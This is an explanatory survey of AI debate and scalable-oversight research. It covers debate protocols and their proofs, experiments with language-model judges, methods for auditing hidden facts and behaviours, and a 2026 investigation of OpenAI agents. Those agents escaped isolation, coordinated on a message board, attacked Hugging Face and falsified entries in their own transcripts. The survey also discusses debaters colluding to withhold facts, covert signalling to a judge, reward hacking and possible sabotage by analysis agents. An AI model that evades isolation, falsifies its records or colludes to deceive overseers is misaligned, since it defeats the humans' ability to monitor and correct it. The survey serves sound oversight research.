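The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 for a broader class. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks an estimate she considers wrong, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob no longer has to locate the error, because he can lower his estimates slightly across all 100 steps. If Alice doesn't know where the error is either, she will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

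This works only if the decomposition is stable, meaning that small errors in judging the smaller claims do not reverse the conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be true is unstable. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance and treats the steps as independent, the conclusion has a 37% chance. Whether the conclusion holds then depends on differences of one percentage point, which are too small for a judge to settle reliably.

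### Sampling the weak points

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into smaller ones, but she also states which of them are true. Bob then either picks one of the smaller claims for the next round or shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once. At the end, the judge checks a single claim directly.

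In their example, a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of her 66 reports must be false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random, and his chance of finding a false report is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false report could change the outcome, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

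The measure used here is fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each of the smaller claims a weight of zero or more, so that any set of claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition. It is about 3.9 when there are 66 supporting papers, and 50 when there are 50 supporting papers. Without knowing which of Alice's claims are true, Bob can pick one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the claim he picks is false with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

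A debate with d rounds catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d), where ρ is the sensitivity. For a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so about 293 debates would be enough to catch a false answer with 99% probability. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgments if each claim is broken into 99 smaller ones.

Li, Xun and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that Bob has a winning reply to each of Alice's dishonest strategies, and that reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. This guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, while Li, Xun and colleagues' newer guarantee holds for each question.

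They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judge for verdicts, without seeing how the judge reaches them. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims are all different, a checker that errs with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d verdicts. For ρ = 4, d = 3 rounds and ε = 0.1, the checker needs at least 52 verdicts.

In the vault, the claim "this is a replay" breaks down into a report on each clock. If the claim is false, exactly one of Alice's two reports is wrong, so Bob can pick a clock at random, have a technician open it, and catch her half the time. This argument has a sensitivity of 2. With ten clocks and a replay whenever an odd number of them is shifted, the sensitivity is 10, the highest possible for ten facts. Facts that are fully complementary in this way always give an argument the highest possible sensitivity.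 An auditor who allows a sensitivity of at most 4 would reject the argument about ten clocks even if Alice were telling the truth.

The proof also requires that an honest Alice can answer each smaller claim. Neither A nor B can, since each knows only one clock. The auditor would first have to pool their facts and let a model with both reports play Alice. The debate could then check her conclusion, if the technician can inspect the clocks.

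### Honest debaters with other aims

A debater that wins with true statements still chooses which ones to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what a debater can do with this freedom. The debater's task is to win, but it also has a latent aim, such as influencing what the judge believes about another matter. It looks for strategies that serve the latent aim without noticeably lowering its chance of winning.

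Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol with step-by-step probabilities serves as a test case. The judge has to tolerate small deviations in Alice's estimates, because samples never match a probability exactly. Alice can therefore shift her estimates slightly in one direction if some hidden fact is true and in the other if it is false. The amount the transcript reveals about that fact is proportional to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift. If Alice halves the shift, she needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount, but each deviation is harder to notice.

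Holland and colleagues propose that the opposing debater also check for deviations that persist over several rounds. This gives the judge more work and leaves Alice less room to signal, but the guarantee covers only this kind of signalling. In a debate about the vault, B could win by truthfully proving the state of the recorder's clock, while citing only the true log entries that make the guard look careless. The auditor would get the right answer about the footage but a biased impression of the guard.

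### What each proof assumes

The proofs differ in what the debaters can find out, how much they can compute, and what would happen if they worked together.

| Result | Access to facts | Computing power | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Both can reveal any part of the question, and cannot falsify it | Unlimited for the debaters, polynomial for the judge | Ruled out by assuming that each plays to win |
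| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Both can run the same computation and consult the same human judgment | Polynomial for the honest side, up to exponential for the other | The honest side must be trying to win |
| Prover-estimator debate | Both can consult the same human judgment | Limited for both | Each must be trying to win |
| Li, Xun and colleagues | Alice can answer every smaller claim; Bob needs only the structure of her argument | Limited for both | Bob must follow the protocol |
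| Young | Each has private knowledge, and debate is assumed to combine it | Both find their best strategies | No side agreements |
| Holland and colleagues | Alice also knows a hidden fact | As in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol | Not needed, because Alice can act alone |

Milgrom and Roberts's argument requires facts that a party can prove and parties with opposing interests. It is about incentives to disclose and places no limit on anyone's computing power.

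Opposed interests usually discourage collusion, because one debater has to give up a win. But in the vault example, A and B each win half their debates whether or not they disclose their clocks, so neither loses anything by agreeing to stay silent. An auditor who looked only at win rates would see the same even split either way.

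## What experiments with debate have found

The proofs about debate assume debaters who always find their best move, but experiments use actual language models. The judge either chooses between two answers or decides whether a single answer is correct. The researchers know the correct answer and count how often the judge gets it right.

They then compare this with a judge who has less help. In some comparisons, the judge sees only the question and the possible answers. In others, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and usually takes the judge's questions. Researchers typically assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that this makes consultancy easy to beat. A debate judge always hears the case for the right answer, while a consultancy judge hears it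 only half the time.

Debate can help only if the debaters have knowledge or skill that the judge lacks. In some experiments the researchers hide facts from the judge, while in others the judge sees the whole problem but is worse at solving it. Only experiments that hide facts test whether debate can extract them. When the judge can see everything, a debater can improve the verdict by pointing out a mistake in a calculation, without revealing any new facts. The auditor in the vault example can easily compare two clocks but doesn't know what they show, so the experiments with hidden facts are closer to the auditor's problem.

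### Debates about a hidden text

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge never saw the story, but the debaters could quote from it. A program marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judge knew which ones to trust. After three rounds, the judge had read at most 900 words of argument.

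| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and in each turn another model picked the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments. A language model that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the text.

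When Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent. But when they made single advisers more persuasive, judges became less accurate.

These results show that debate can bring out facts the judge doesn't have. But both debaters had read the whole story, as if A and B in the vault could each read both clocks.

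### Judges who can see the whole problem

Debate has a smaller advantage over consultancy when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the gains were smaller on these tasks. The advantage also shrank in the hidden-text experiments when judges could read the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments.

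Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate still helps. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. One copy of a model proposed a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic, and the proposer defended a solution it had chosen itself, so the experiment did not force any model to argue for an answer that contradicted its own assessment.

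The researchers scored the judge separately on recognizing correct solutions and recognizing wrong ones, then averaged the two scores, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. They also examined transcripts where the judge reached the right verdict to see whether it had checked the solution itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Verdicts the judge checked, without and with a critic |
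|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The top gain depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The bottom two results are indistinguishable from zero.

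Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and neither held in the other two. With only five pairings, the researchers cannot separate these conditions from general differences in ability.

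Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement did as well as judges who saw the full debate, and the two groups agreed on 94 to 99% of verdicts. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judge had in effect acquired the critic's ability to assess the solution. That ability would not help in the vault example, where B's own estimate is 50% and the judge needs the fact that B knows.

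### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human judges and weaker AI judges on the same material. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three rounds. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

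Among 92 people, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4% switched the other way. Among 80 people who instead questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The improvement among people who read a debate is statistically significant, but they started below chance, so they had more room to improve. In a sample of 92, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than random guessing. The final 9-point difference between the two groups could also easily be due to chance.

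Combining several people's verdicts seems to help. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve on their individual verdicts.

The results for language models were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which might be due to chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results seem to contradict those of Khan and colleagues, whose language-model judges benefited a great deal. The difference is probably that the models in the newer experiment had already learned the facts in training, as their high starting scores suggest. Khan and colleagues' judges started near 50% because they hadn't read the stories they were asked about.

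People improved in both experiments, but they reached 88% with the hidden stories and only 58% here. This may be because a program verified quotations from the stories, while the judges here had only the debaters' word and were not allowed to look anything up. An auditor who wants to use debate to extract facts should therefore give the debaters some way to prove them, such as a program that confirms what a clock's log contains.

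### Experts who may change their minds

In most debates, a debater must keep defending its answer even if the opponent has convinced it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed this rule. They told two expert models to find the truth together. In each round, each expert identifies the crux, the premise or step the disagreement depends on, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The experts stop when they agree, or after five rounds. The judge then reads the exchange and decides.

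Jiang and colleagues selected 620 multiple-choice questions from three expert-level sets, keeping only those that exactly one of the two experts got right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the share of correct answers. "Two advisers" means that both experts argued for their own answers without seeing each other's arguments.

| Experts | Judge alone | Debate | Two advisers | Disagreement resolution | Better expert alone |
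|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Choosing between the two experts by coin toss would give 50%, so the debates did not help these judges tell which expert was right. Disagreement resolution did better on average, but for the GPT-4o and Claude pair it was worse than letting the experts argue separately, and far worse than always believing Claude. GPT-4o often changed sides. Half of its changes were from the wrong answer to the right one, and 36% were from right to wrong.

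The judge also contributed little. Each pair of experts agreed on at least 96% of its questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. So the protocol mostly measures whether two experts can settle a question between themselves. Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are honest and say that dishonest ones would undermine this protocol as well as debate. If A and B had agreed to keep quiet about their clocks, a judge that accepts nearly every joint answer would probably accept theirs.

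Debate did much worse here than in three of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, and several differences in design may explain why. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a correct solution, whereas Jiang and colleagues' debaters had to defend their original answers to the end. Jiang and colleagues' judges were also both small models, and Elasky and colleagues' smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, did not benefit from debate either. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with the GPT-4o and Claude pair, debate scored about 3 points higher than disagreement resolution, but with the weakest judges it scored about 6 points lower.

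Their protocol also requires the experts to disagree. In the vault example, A and B both report 50%, so they have no disagreement to resolve. Telling them to examine the evidence together might still lead them to mention their clocks, but the experiment didn't test this because it included only questions on which the experts had different answers.

### Measuring what a protocol rewards

All the results so far measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure if the aim is to make models honest. They imagine a protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly pick the right answer to easy questions, so the judge would be very accurate, but a lying model would do just as well as an honest one.

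Their benchmark therefore measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The researchers run the protocol once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let p_T be the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p_F the probability the judge gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

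If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0. If no model gives advice, the measure depends only on what the judge already thinks, because a model then scores well by agreeing with the judge.

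In a small demonstration, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as debaters and advisers, some of them with a calculator. They used a version of the measure based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and whether the debaters spoke at the same time. The judge scored 1.24 without advice and 1.23 after reading one argument without asking questions. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, apparently because talking to the judge gave a lying adviser more chances to mislead it. Debate's lead over no advice was therefore modest, and most of its lead over consultancy arose because consultancy did much worse than no advice.

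In a debate where identical models speak at the same time, the measure is equivalent to a score for the judge's accuracy, because the transcript is the same whichever debater counts as honest. This is no longer true if the debaters hold different facts, because A arguing for a replay against B is a different debate from B arguing for a replay against A. Researchers would then have to run both and average the results. If neither model mentions its clock, the judge is at 50% in every run and the difference is 0.

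In all of the experiments above, researchers only prompted the debaters or selected among their arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model learned to write solutions and to criticize them. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. When the model was trained on the true answers, the share reached 77.3%.

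The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, the judge favoured longer comments, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it won almost every debate. The researchers solved this by limiting criticism to 150 words, though they note that a short limit can stop the critic from explaining itself properly. An auditor's debaters might need more words if they had to present many facts.

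### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gives the two debaters different facts that the judge has to combine. The debaters read the same story or saw the same problem, and in most cases they were copies of one model. Jiang and colleagues' experts were different models and no doubt had different knowledge, but the researchers did not control which model had which knowledge, and one expert already had the right answer. A brief search found no experiment that splits the facts between opposing debaters, though one may exist. HiddenBench splits the facts among its agents, but they share a goal and there is no judge.

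Such an experiment would not be difficult to build. Researchers could generate hundreds of puzzles like the vault, each with a different story, in which the answer depends on whether exactly one of two facts is true. Each debater would get one of the facts and a randomly assigned side. A program would confirm any fact a debater chose to reveal. The judge would know the rule but neither fact.

| Condition | What each model knows | What the judge receives |
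|---|---|---|
| No advice | Not applicable | The rule only |
| Full information | Not applicable | The rule and both facts |
| Ordinary debate | Both facts | A debate |
| Split debate | One fact | A debate |
| Split advice | One fact | Two separate arguments |
| Direct questions | One fact | Each model's answer when asked for its fact |

The full-information condition tests whether the judge can combine the facts at all. Ordinary debate tests whether the judge can follow a debate on these puzzles, and comparing it with split debate isolates the effect of dividing the facts. Split advice shows whether the exchange between the debaters adds anything.

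HiddenBench could supply less artificial tasks. In its evacuation task, one debater could know that the river is high and that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the other could know about the dam and the fire. Neither could rule out a route alone. These tasks would test something slightly different, because a debater can guess that a high river counts against the bridge but can't tell which side a single clock favours. HiddenBench has only 65 tasks, so an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

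The researchers should record which facts the debaters reveal as well as how often the judge is right. Suppose the judge combines the facts correctly whenever both are revealed, and otherwise guesses with even odds. If both are revealed in a share d of the debates, the judge is right in a share 1/2 + d/2 of them. An accuracy of 75% therefore means both facts were revealed in half the debates. The debaters might leave facts out by accident, or the one who speaks last might reveal its fact only when doing so helps it win. More reminders might solve the first problem but not the second. The researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether the missing facts are mostly ones that would have made the debater holding them lose.

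The debaters would also need training on wins and losses. Models that have only read the rules may reveal their facts because they are used to being helpful, and they could stop once they learn what wins. The calculation for the vault predicts that debaters who take turns before a judge who infers nothing from silence will learn not to reveal their clocks.

The most important comparison is with asking the models directly. If they answer honestly, the judge learns both facts and doesn't need a debate. So the experiment should include models that researchers have trained to withhold their fact, like the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. The result would favour debate if the judge of a split debate was clearly more accurate than a judge who questioned the same models directly, nearly as accurate as a judge with full information, and remained so as the debaters trained. If ordinary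 debate worked but the judge's accuracy in split debate stayed near 50%, the success with hidden stories would have depended on giving both debaters the whole story.

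## Checking the combined answer

Suppose the auditor has obtained a report on each clock, whether through questions, probes, rewards or debate, and has concluded that the footage is a replay. Before relying on that conclusion, the auditor has four separate questions to answer:

- Is each piece true?
- Does the conclusion follow from the pieces?
- Is a piece missing that would reverse the conclusion?
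- Do the sources that agree have independent grounds for what they report?

### Errors in the pieces

If a conclusion needs five pieces of information, and each is independently right with probability 0.95, all five are right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. To raise that to 0.95, each piece would have to be right with probability 0.99. If the errors are not independent, the chance that all five are right could be anywhere from 0.75, if no two errors ever occur together, to 0.95, if all five always occur together.

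The conclusion may still be right when a piece is wrong, because some errors don't matter and others cancel out. In the vault example, two reports that are each right with probability 0.9 give the right answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, where 0.1² is the chance that both are wrong and the errors cancel out. A single false report reverses the answer without making it look implausible, because all four combinations of reports are possible.

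If a technician opens one of the clocks and checks it, the probability that the combined answer is right rises from 0.82 to 0.90. If one report is more reliable than the other, the technician should inspect the clock whose report is less reliable. Suppose A's report on the camera's clock is right with probability 0.99 and B's report on the recorder's clock with probability 0.9, so that the combined answer is right with probability 0.89. Inspecting the camera's clock would raise this only to 0.90, while inspecting the recorder's would raise it to 0.99.

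The auditor gets these reliability figures from cases in which a technician knows the true setting. The auditor needs 59 correct reports in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's reports are right at least 95% of the time. This applies to the real case only if the model can't tell it from the test cases, since a model that lies only in the real case would pass every test.

### Whether the conclusion follows

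The auditor can give the rule and the reports to a fresh reasoner, without revealing the proposed answer, and check whether it reaches the same answer. This is a weak test if the reasoner could have guessed the answer. Wan, Wu and colleagues found that groups of agents often answered correctly without having put the relevant facts together.

The auditor learns more by reversing one report at a time and asking again. In the vault example, each reversal must change the answer. A reasoner that ignores the clocks and judges by whether the footage looks smooth will give the same answer regardless of the reports, and the auditor will notice. In the evacuation task from HiddenBench, reversing the report about the dam should make West City a possible destination again, while reversing the one about privacy at the school should make no difference.

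Two clocks give four combinations to try, and ten give 1,024, which a program can still check. A long argument in ordinary language is harder to test this way, and may contain an error that nobody can find in a practical amount of time.

The test also does not check whether the rule is correct. Suppose the guard's screen has its own clock that nobody mentioned, and the footage is a replay if an odd number of the three clocks are shifted. Both reports could then be true and the inference from them valid, but the answer would be wrong whenever the screen's clock is shifted.

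### Pieces that the search missed

Someone other than the auditor can estimate how much a search misses by planting known facts in the models and having the auditor search as usual. If the auditor finds 14 of 20 planted facts, the estimated recall (the share of the facts present that the search finds) is 70%.

When a search recovers 14 of only 20 planted facts, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is wide, from roughly 46% to 88%. A search with a true recall of 46% would recover 14 or more facts only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 88% would recover 14 or fewer about as rarely. Planting 200 facts and recovering 140 would narrow the interval to about 63% to 76%.

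The auditor needs high recall when an answer depends on several pieces. If a search finds each piece with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it finds every piece of a five-piece answer only 17% of the time. At the low and high ends of the interval around 0.7, the figure is 2% and 53%.

Some of the planted facts should therefore come in complementary pairs, with one half in model A and the other in model B. A pair counts as recovered only if the auditor draws the joint conclusion. A search that finds 70% of single facts may find only about half of the pairs, and it may find even fewer if it looks for facts that seem important on their own.

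Planting a fact in a model leaves traces, as it did in the early Taboo models, so planted facts may be easier to recover than facts a model withholds. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, including false facts and secret words. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The differences alone suggested what the training had been about. When the researchers added the differences to a model's activations, the model produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

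An AI investigator with access to these results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only talk to the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the planted material less well. A fact that a model picked up during ordinary training, or had just read from a clock, would leave no such trace.

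Recall also depends on how the behaviour was planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. Half the versions learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using good examples either alone or with penalties for confessing.

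An AI investigator questioned each model with various tools and finished with ten guesses at the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, at least one guess was right in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received no penalties. This fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received penalties. If an auditor planted facts through documents without penalties and the real secrets resembled those of the hardest group, the test could overstate recall by more than a factor of two.

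These were habits rather than facts, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a clock. As with the copies trained to deny a fact, the auditor should plant facts in several ways and rely on the lowest recall. For the vault, the most realistic way is to have a technician shift a real clock during the model's normal work.

The auditor should count a planted fact as recovered only if it appears correctly in the final account, not just somewhere in a tool's output. The investigator in *AuditBench* sometimes had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and summaries of its conversations described this, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

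### Agreement between copies

Suppose the camera's clock was equally likely to be shifted or not before any model reported, and three models, each right 90% of the time, all report that it is shifted. If their errors are independent, the report is correct with probability 99.9%. If they always make the same errors, the probability is 90%, the same as for one model. If they share a single reading four times out of five and are independent otherwise, it is only about 92%.

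Copies of one model are probably close to the dependent end of this range. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, had three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write out their reasoning on 100 school mathematics problems, each in a different role (methodical solver, skeptical verifier or concise expert). A separate model converted each text into a vector. The average similarity between the vectors was 0.888, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and it was about 0.90 on a set of harder problems.

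Similar texts don't prove that the errors are the same. Three correct explanations of one problem would also resemble each other, and Patel acknowledges that the measure doesn't fully separate similarity of topic from similarity of reasoning. The measure also depends on which model produces the numbers.

The accuracy figures are more direct evidence. In three runs, a single answer from the model was right on 79 to 82% of the problems, and the majority answer out of five was right on 84 to 86%. If each answer were right 82% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority answer would be right about 96% of the time. The model evidently tends to fail on the same problems each time. Giving the copies different roles did not clearly help.

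An auditor can measure how far two models' errors depend on each other by testing both on cases with known answers. If each model is wrong in 10% of 200 cases, independent errors would coincide in about two of them. If they coincide in 15, the second model's agreement adds little evidence that an answer is correct.

Different models are not necessarily independent either. If A and a second service both read the camera's clock from the same falsified display, both will be wrong, however differently their developers built them. The auditor should trace each report to its original source and count separate sources rather than models.

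### Records of what the models did

An auditor can use records of what models did at the time to check a report without taking the models' word for it. An investigation of about 1,200 OpenAI agents in August 2026 illustrates what such records can establish.

In July, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but many found a way to communicate and set up a message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate. They spent six days on site at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,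 2026).

The investigators had the contents of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. To assemble a single account, the investigators traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. They also had an AI model search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people.

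The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the median error was 12 seconds. Errors could reach hours in stretches with few known times.

The investigators also tested how complete their material was. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Of 100 messages they drew at random, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the author for only three of those 15 in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and found the author for 25%. So searching for signs of the attack had missed most of the activity behind it.

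OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it had selected every agent whose transcript showed use of the message board. The investigators drew 100 messages again:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the probable agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One miss in 100 is, by itself, compatible with as many as about 5% of authors being missing. Parts of many transcripts were also missing, so they estimate that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

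This test has an advantage over planting facts because the messages were real, so nobody had to imitate how agents hide things. But it covers only the main board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, and the investigators believe these messages made up a small part of the total, though they could not measure it precisely.

With the fuller set, the investigators found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of their own transcripts, or about 7%. The cases they saw were small tests and easy to recognize. The true share is probably higher, because their search missed some falsified entries that they knew about from other evidence. They also could not rule out subtler falsification.

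The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also responsible for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data from an early graph. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

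The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but were not confident they would have detected any. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from the analysis agents this time but thinks this will probably change.

By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to a system that ran the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators consider it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they cannot rule it out. They could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

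In the vault, similar records would show whether A and B have already compared clocks, which interviews can't establish, and what A read from its clock before anyone asked. A system that A cannot alter must keep the log. The auditor should copy the log before questioning A and have a different model analyse it, since a copy of A may share A's blind spots or be biased in its favour.

### A piece that its holder may not reveal

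Sometimes the owner of a model wants the auditor to accept a conclusion but is not allowed to share the facts behind it. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of an AI that concludes from an employee's medical records that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to verify this but has no right to see the records.

Cryptographers have long known how to prove the result of an ordinary computation in zero knowledge, so that the person checking it learns only that the claim is true. The medical example is harder because the check also depends on a physician's judgement. In another example, a company wants to show that a secret molecule has certain properties, and the check depends on laboratory tests. Computer scientists call such an outside source an oracle and treat it as something that answers questions but whose workings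 are hidden.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can provide zero-knowledge checks for all computations that use an oracle. The proof assumes a random oracle, whose answers are chosen at random but fixed in advance. The result holds even if the verifier, who does the checking, may take much longer than the original computation and only has to catch cheaters with limited computing power. It also holds if the verifier may learn part of the secret, as long as it can't recover the whole secret or find another one that would pass the same check.

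A simplified version of the molecule example illustrates the proof. Suppose there are m tests and 2^m possible molecules, and each molecule passes each test with probability 1/2. The company claims that at least one molecule passes every test, but keeps secret which one. An outsider has practically no chance of finding such a molecule, because each molecule passes all m tests with probability 2^−m. The verifier can't assume the claim is true, because there is about a 37% chance that no molecule passes every test.

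A dishonest company can pick a molecule at random and carry out the proof as if that molecule had passed every test. The verifier may ask the laboratory about any molecule, but unless it asks about the one the company picked, it sees the same messages and test results as it would if that molecule had passed. To catch the cheating, the verifier must have the secret molecule tested, which requires knowing which molecule it is. A check that reliably catches cheating therefore also reveals an honest company's secret.

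This depends on the test results being random, so that the result for one molecule gives no information about any other. Real laboratory results have patterns, so a private check may well exist for a particular case. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every case.

Adding a second debater does not help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one of them knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the verifier in the proof.

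Chiesa and colleagues also show a way around the problem. The oracle signs each question and answer together, using a digital signature that anyone can check but only the oracle can produce. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a set of signed answers from which the conclusion follows, without showing the questions or the answers. The verifier can check this proof without consulting the laboratory.

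This construction works for every such computation if collision-resistant hash functions exist. These are functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, and cryptographers already rely on them widely. The verifier also has to trust the signer, here the laboratory, to sign only genuine results and keep its signing key secret. The laboratory still sees the molecule.

The recorder in the vault could sign its clock readings in the same way. B could then prove that the footage is a replay without revealing the reading. The claim would have to name the recorder and the time; otherwise B could choose whichever signed reading supported its answer. The proof would also not show whether another clock matters.

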